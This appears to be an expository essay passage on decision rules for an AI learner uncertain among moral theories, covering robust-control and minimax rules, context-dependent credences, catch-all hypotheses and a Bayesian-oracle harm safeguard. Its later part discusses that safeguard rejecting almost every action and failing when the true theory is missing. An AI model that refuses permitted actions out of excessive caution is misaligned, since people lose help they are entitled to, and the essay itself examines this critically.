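The learner could keep its credences and change how it acts on them. According to the minimax rule, introduced by the statistician Abraham Wald, it should choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* points out that this rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation and ignores the evidence about how likely the worst outcome is.

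The economists Hansen and Sargent developed a more moderate rule. It judges each act by its highest expected loss under any probability distribution whose KL divergence from the model's is at most some radius C. With a radius of 0.02 nats, an outcome with a 50% probability in the model could have a probability of up to about 60%, and a harm with a 0.1% probability could have one of about 1.2%. If an act gains 1 unit when the harm doesn't occur and loses 500 when it does, its expected value is about +0.5 according to the model. In the worst case within the radius, it is about −5.2, so a cautious learner refuses.

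This rule guards especially well against rare disasters, whose estimated probabilities can be off by a large factor even when the divergence is small. But the learner has to choose the radius. At 0.5 nats, the harm estimated at 0.1% could have a probability of nearly 13%, and as the radius grows, the rule approaches minimax.

The rule can also restore some hedging if the learner applies it to its credences in moral theories. After 1,000 judgments in the lying example, B has a credence of about 10⁻²³. With a radius of 0.05 nats, the learner must still consider a credence in B of up to 0.11%, which is just enough to rule out the doctor's lie. But a theory that isn't on the list has a credence of zero, and any distribution that gives it more than zero is infinitely far away, so no finite radius would make the learner consider the missing theory. Applying the rule to predictions of people's judgments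 doesn't solve this either, because the learner would still evaluate the results using a false theory's values.

*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that separates what a decision-maker believes from how cautious it wants to be. The rule starts with the posterior over models, lets the credences vary by an amount that depends on the desired caution, and judges each act by its worst result within that range. One version would let any theory count for up to ten times its credence, so a theory with 1% could count as if it had 10%.

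Their rule works with many measures of risk, including expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Expected shortfall would suit a learner that mainly wants to avoid disasters. They show that averaging the shortfalls from different models can make a decision-maker less cautious when it is more uncertain. For example, suppose a disaster means a loss of 100 units and the learner looks at the worst 5% of outcomes. If it knows that the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected shortfall is 100. If it is unsure whether the chance is 0% or 10%, the shortfalls under the two models are 0 and 100, which average only 50. The new rule avoids this by combining the models before measuring the risk.

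But the extra caution depends on uncertainty among the candidates. Van Oosten and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, their rule comes to agree with a single model as the posterior settles on it. Multiplying B's credence of 10⁻²³ by ten makes no practical difference. Van Oosten and Wang therefore treat misspecification as a separate problem and add an adjustment based on KL divergence.

### Different credences in different cases

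The learner in the lying example could keep separate credences in A and B for each kind of case. It would then follow A about presents and B about doctors, and make no mistakes. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect that different theories suit different cases. It treats moral theories as strategies for agents with limited time and computing power, who must trade off how many of the affected parties they consider against how far ahead they reason. A simple rule may work well in an emergency that leaves no time to calculate, while a decision about one family may allow much deeper thought.

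*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) develops a version where credences vary even between the options in a single decision. In its example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a supply of insulin in the left-hand one. The country is under blockade, so the insulin may save many lives. But the robot is bad at predicting how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian evaluation of the left-hand room is unreliable.

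The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory of duties. For the left-hand room, it multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 because the prediction is unreliable, which leaves 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the theory of duties. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.13 and 0.87. For the right-hand room, both evaluations are reliable, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

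This method can choose an option that every theory considers worse. Szabo and Modgil show this with two forms of utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, values the left-hand room at 1 and the right-hand room at 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculates otherwise, values them at 4 and 3. Suppose the robot has so little computing power that all its calculations are unreliable, but two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule in favour of saving the patient. For the left-hand room both theories lose the same share of their credence, so the figures remain 0.6 and 0.4. For the right-hand room they become 0.13 and 0.87. The weighted values are

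left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

The robot goes to the right-hand room, although both theories rank the left-hand room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate this principle.

They argue that the result is less strange than it looks, because it resembles Simpson's paradox. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the robot evaluates the left-hand room mainly by a theory that gives low scores and the right-hand room mainly by one that gives high scores.

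The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but doesn't show that the robot chose well. The zero point of a moral theory's scale is often arbitrary, unlike an admission rate of zero. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, they become 1 and 0, and the difference between them stays the same. But the weighted values are now 1 for the left-hand room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. A choice about which room to save shouldn't depend on where a scale's zero is set. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences by these particular formulas.

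A learner can avoid both problems by using the same credences for every option within a decision and changing them only between kinds of decision. If every theory ranks the left-hand room higher, the learner will too, whatever the shared credences are. But the conflict can return over a series of decisions. Suppose the best predictor of judgments about transport gives young people's welfare twice the weight of old people's, while the best predictor of judgments about health does the reverse. The learner adopts a transport policy that gives the young 2 units and takes 3 from the old, then a health policy that gives the old 2 and takes 3 from the young. Each policy seems worthwhile by the theory used to judge it. Together they leave each group 1 unit worse off, so both theories would reject the pair.

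The learner also has to sort cases into kinds before it can choose a theory for each. If the kinds are broad, it may treat the doctor's lie as just another comforting lie and follow A. If they are very narrow, it will have few judgments about each kind and none about new kinds.

### Leaving room for an unknown theory

All these methods work with theories that the learner has already thought of. The learner could instead reserve some credence for the possibility that none of them is right. To update this credence, though, it needs to know how probable the evidence would be if they were all wrong. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding such a catch-all hypothesis generally has substantial effects on the posterior.

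In the running example, the result depends heavily on what the catch-all predicts. If it always predicts an even split of opinion, then after 1,000 judgments, 900 of them "wrong", the evidence favors the theory that predicts 80% over the catch-all by more than 10¹⁴³ to 1, and the credence reserved for the catch-all has effectively disappeared. If the catch-all instead starts by treating every possible share of "wrong" answers as equally likely and updates with each judgment, the evidence favors it over the 80% theory by about 2 × 10¹⁴ to 1. The learner can then correctly conclude that the theory fits badly, but the catch-all doesn't specify which acts are right.

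The learner could keep a fixed credence, whatever the evidence, that the true theory is missing from its candidates, and treat this as a reason for caution. Suppose that credence is 5%, and that if the true theory is missing, a certain irreversible act has a one-in-five chance of losing 1,000 units. The expected loss is 10 units, which outweighs a gain of 1. If the learner could reverse the act after losing only 10 units, the expected loss would be 0.1 and the act would be worth trying. This reasoning favours reversible acts, and it can also justify taking the time to ask people or defer to them. But the learner has to guess the one-in-five chance and the 1,000 units, because no candidate theory supplies them.

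Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a more formal safeguard for AI systems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare it to consulting a committee of experts when you know that one member has the correct theory but not which one. If you act only when even the most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too. The theories in the paper describe how the world produces observations and harm, so applying the method to moral theories goes beyond what the paper proposes.

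A learner can consider only the theories that are still plausible and, as a safeguard, assume the highest risk of harm that any of them predicts. It ranks the theories by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories have credences of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 90%. Averaging these predictions, weighted by credence, gives a risk of 3.6%. With α = 0.05, the learner excludes the third theory and assumes a risk of 20%. With α just below 0.005, it includes the third theory and assumes a risk of 90%.

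Bengio and colleagues prove that the true risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, never higher than the one the safeguard assumes, provided that

α < δ × prior credence in the true theory

If the true theory started with a credence of 10% and the learner wants to be 95% sure, α must be below 0.005. If the true theory isn't a candidate, its prior credence is zero and no value of α works. The posterior would still settle on the KL-closest theory, but the guarantee about harm would no longer hold. In the lying example, A would soon be the only theory that counted as plausible under the safeguard, and the doctor's lie is harmless according to A.

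Even when the true theory is a candidate, a cautious learner gives up reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a simulated gambling machine that has ten options with unknown payouts and explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. Limiting the risk of each action separately also gives little protection over time. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

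An agent that refuses to use the machine loses only its reward. In moral decisions, doing nothing can be the most harmful option, as it would be for the children who need Alice's bed nets. Suppose one plausible theory predicts grave harm to the farmers if the town diverts the river, and another predicts grave harm to the town if it doesn't. The safeguard would reject both options. A temporary diversion might allow time to consult more people, but a season without water could ruin the farms, and the people the learner consults may be the ones who use the water.
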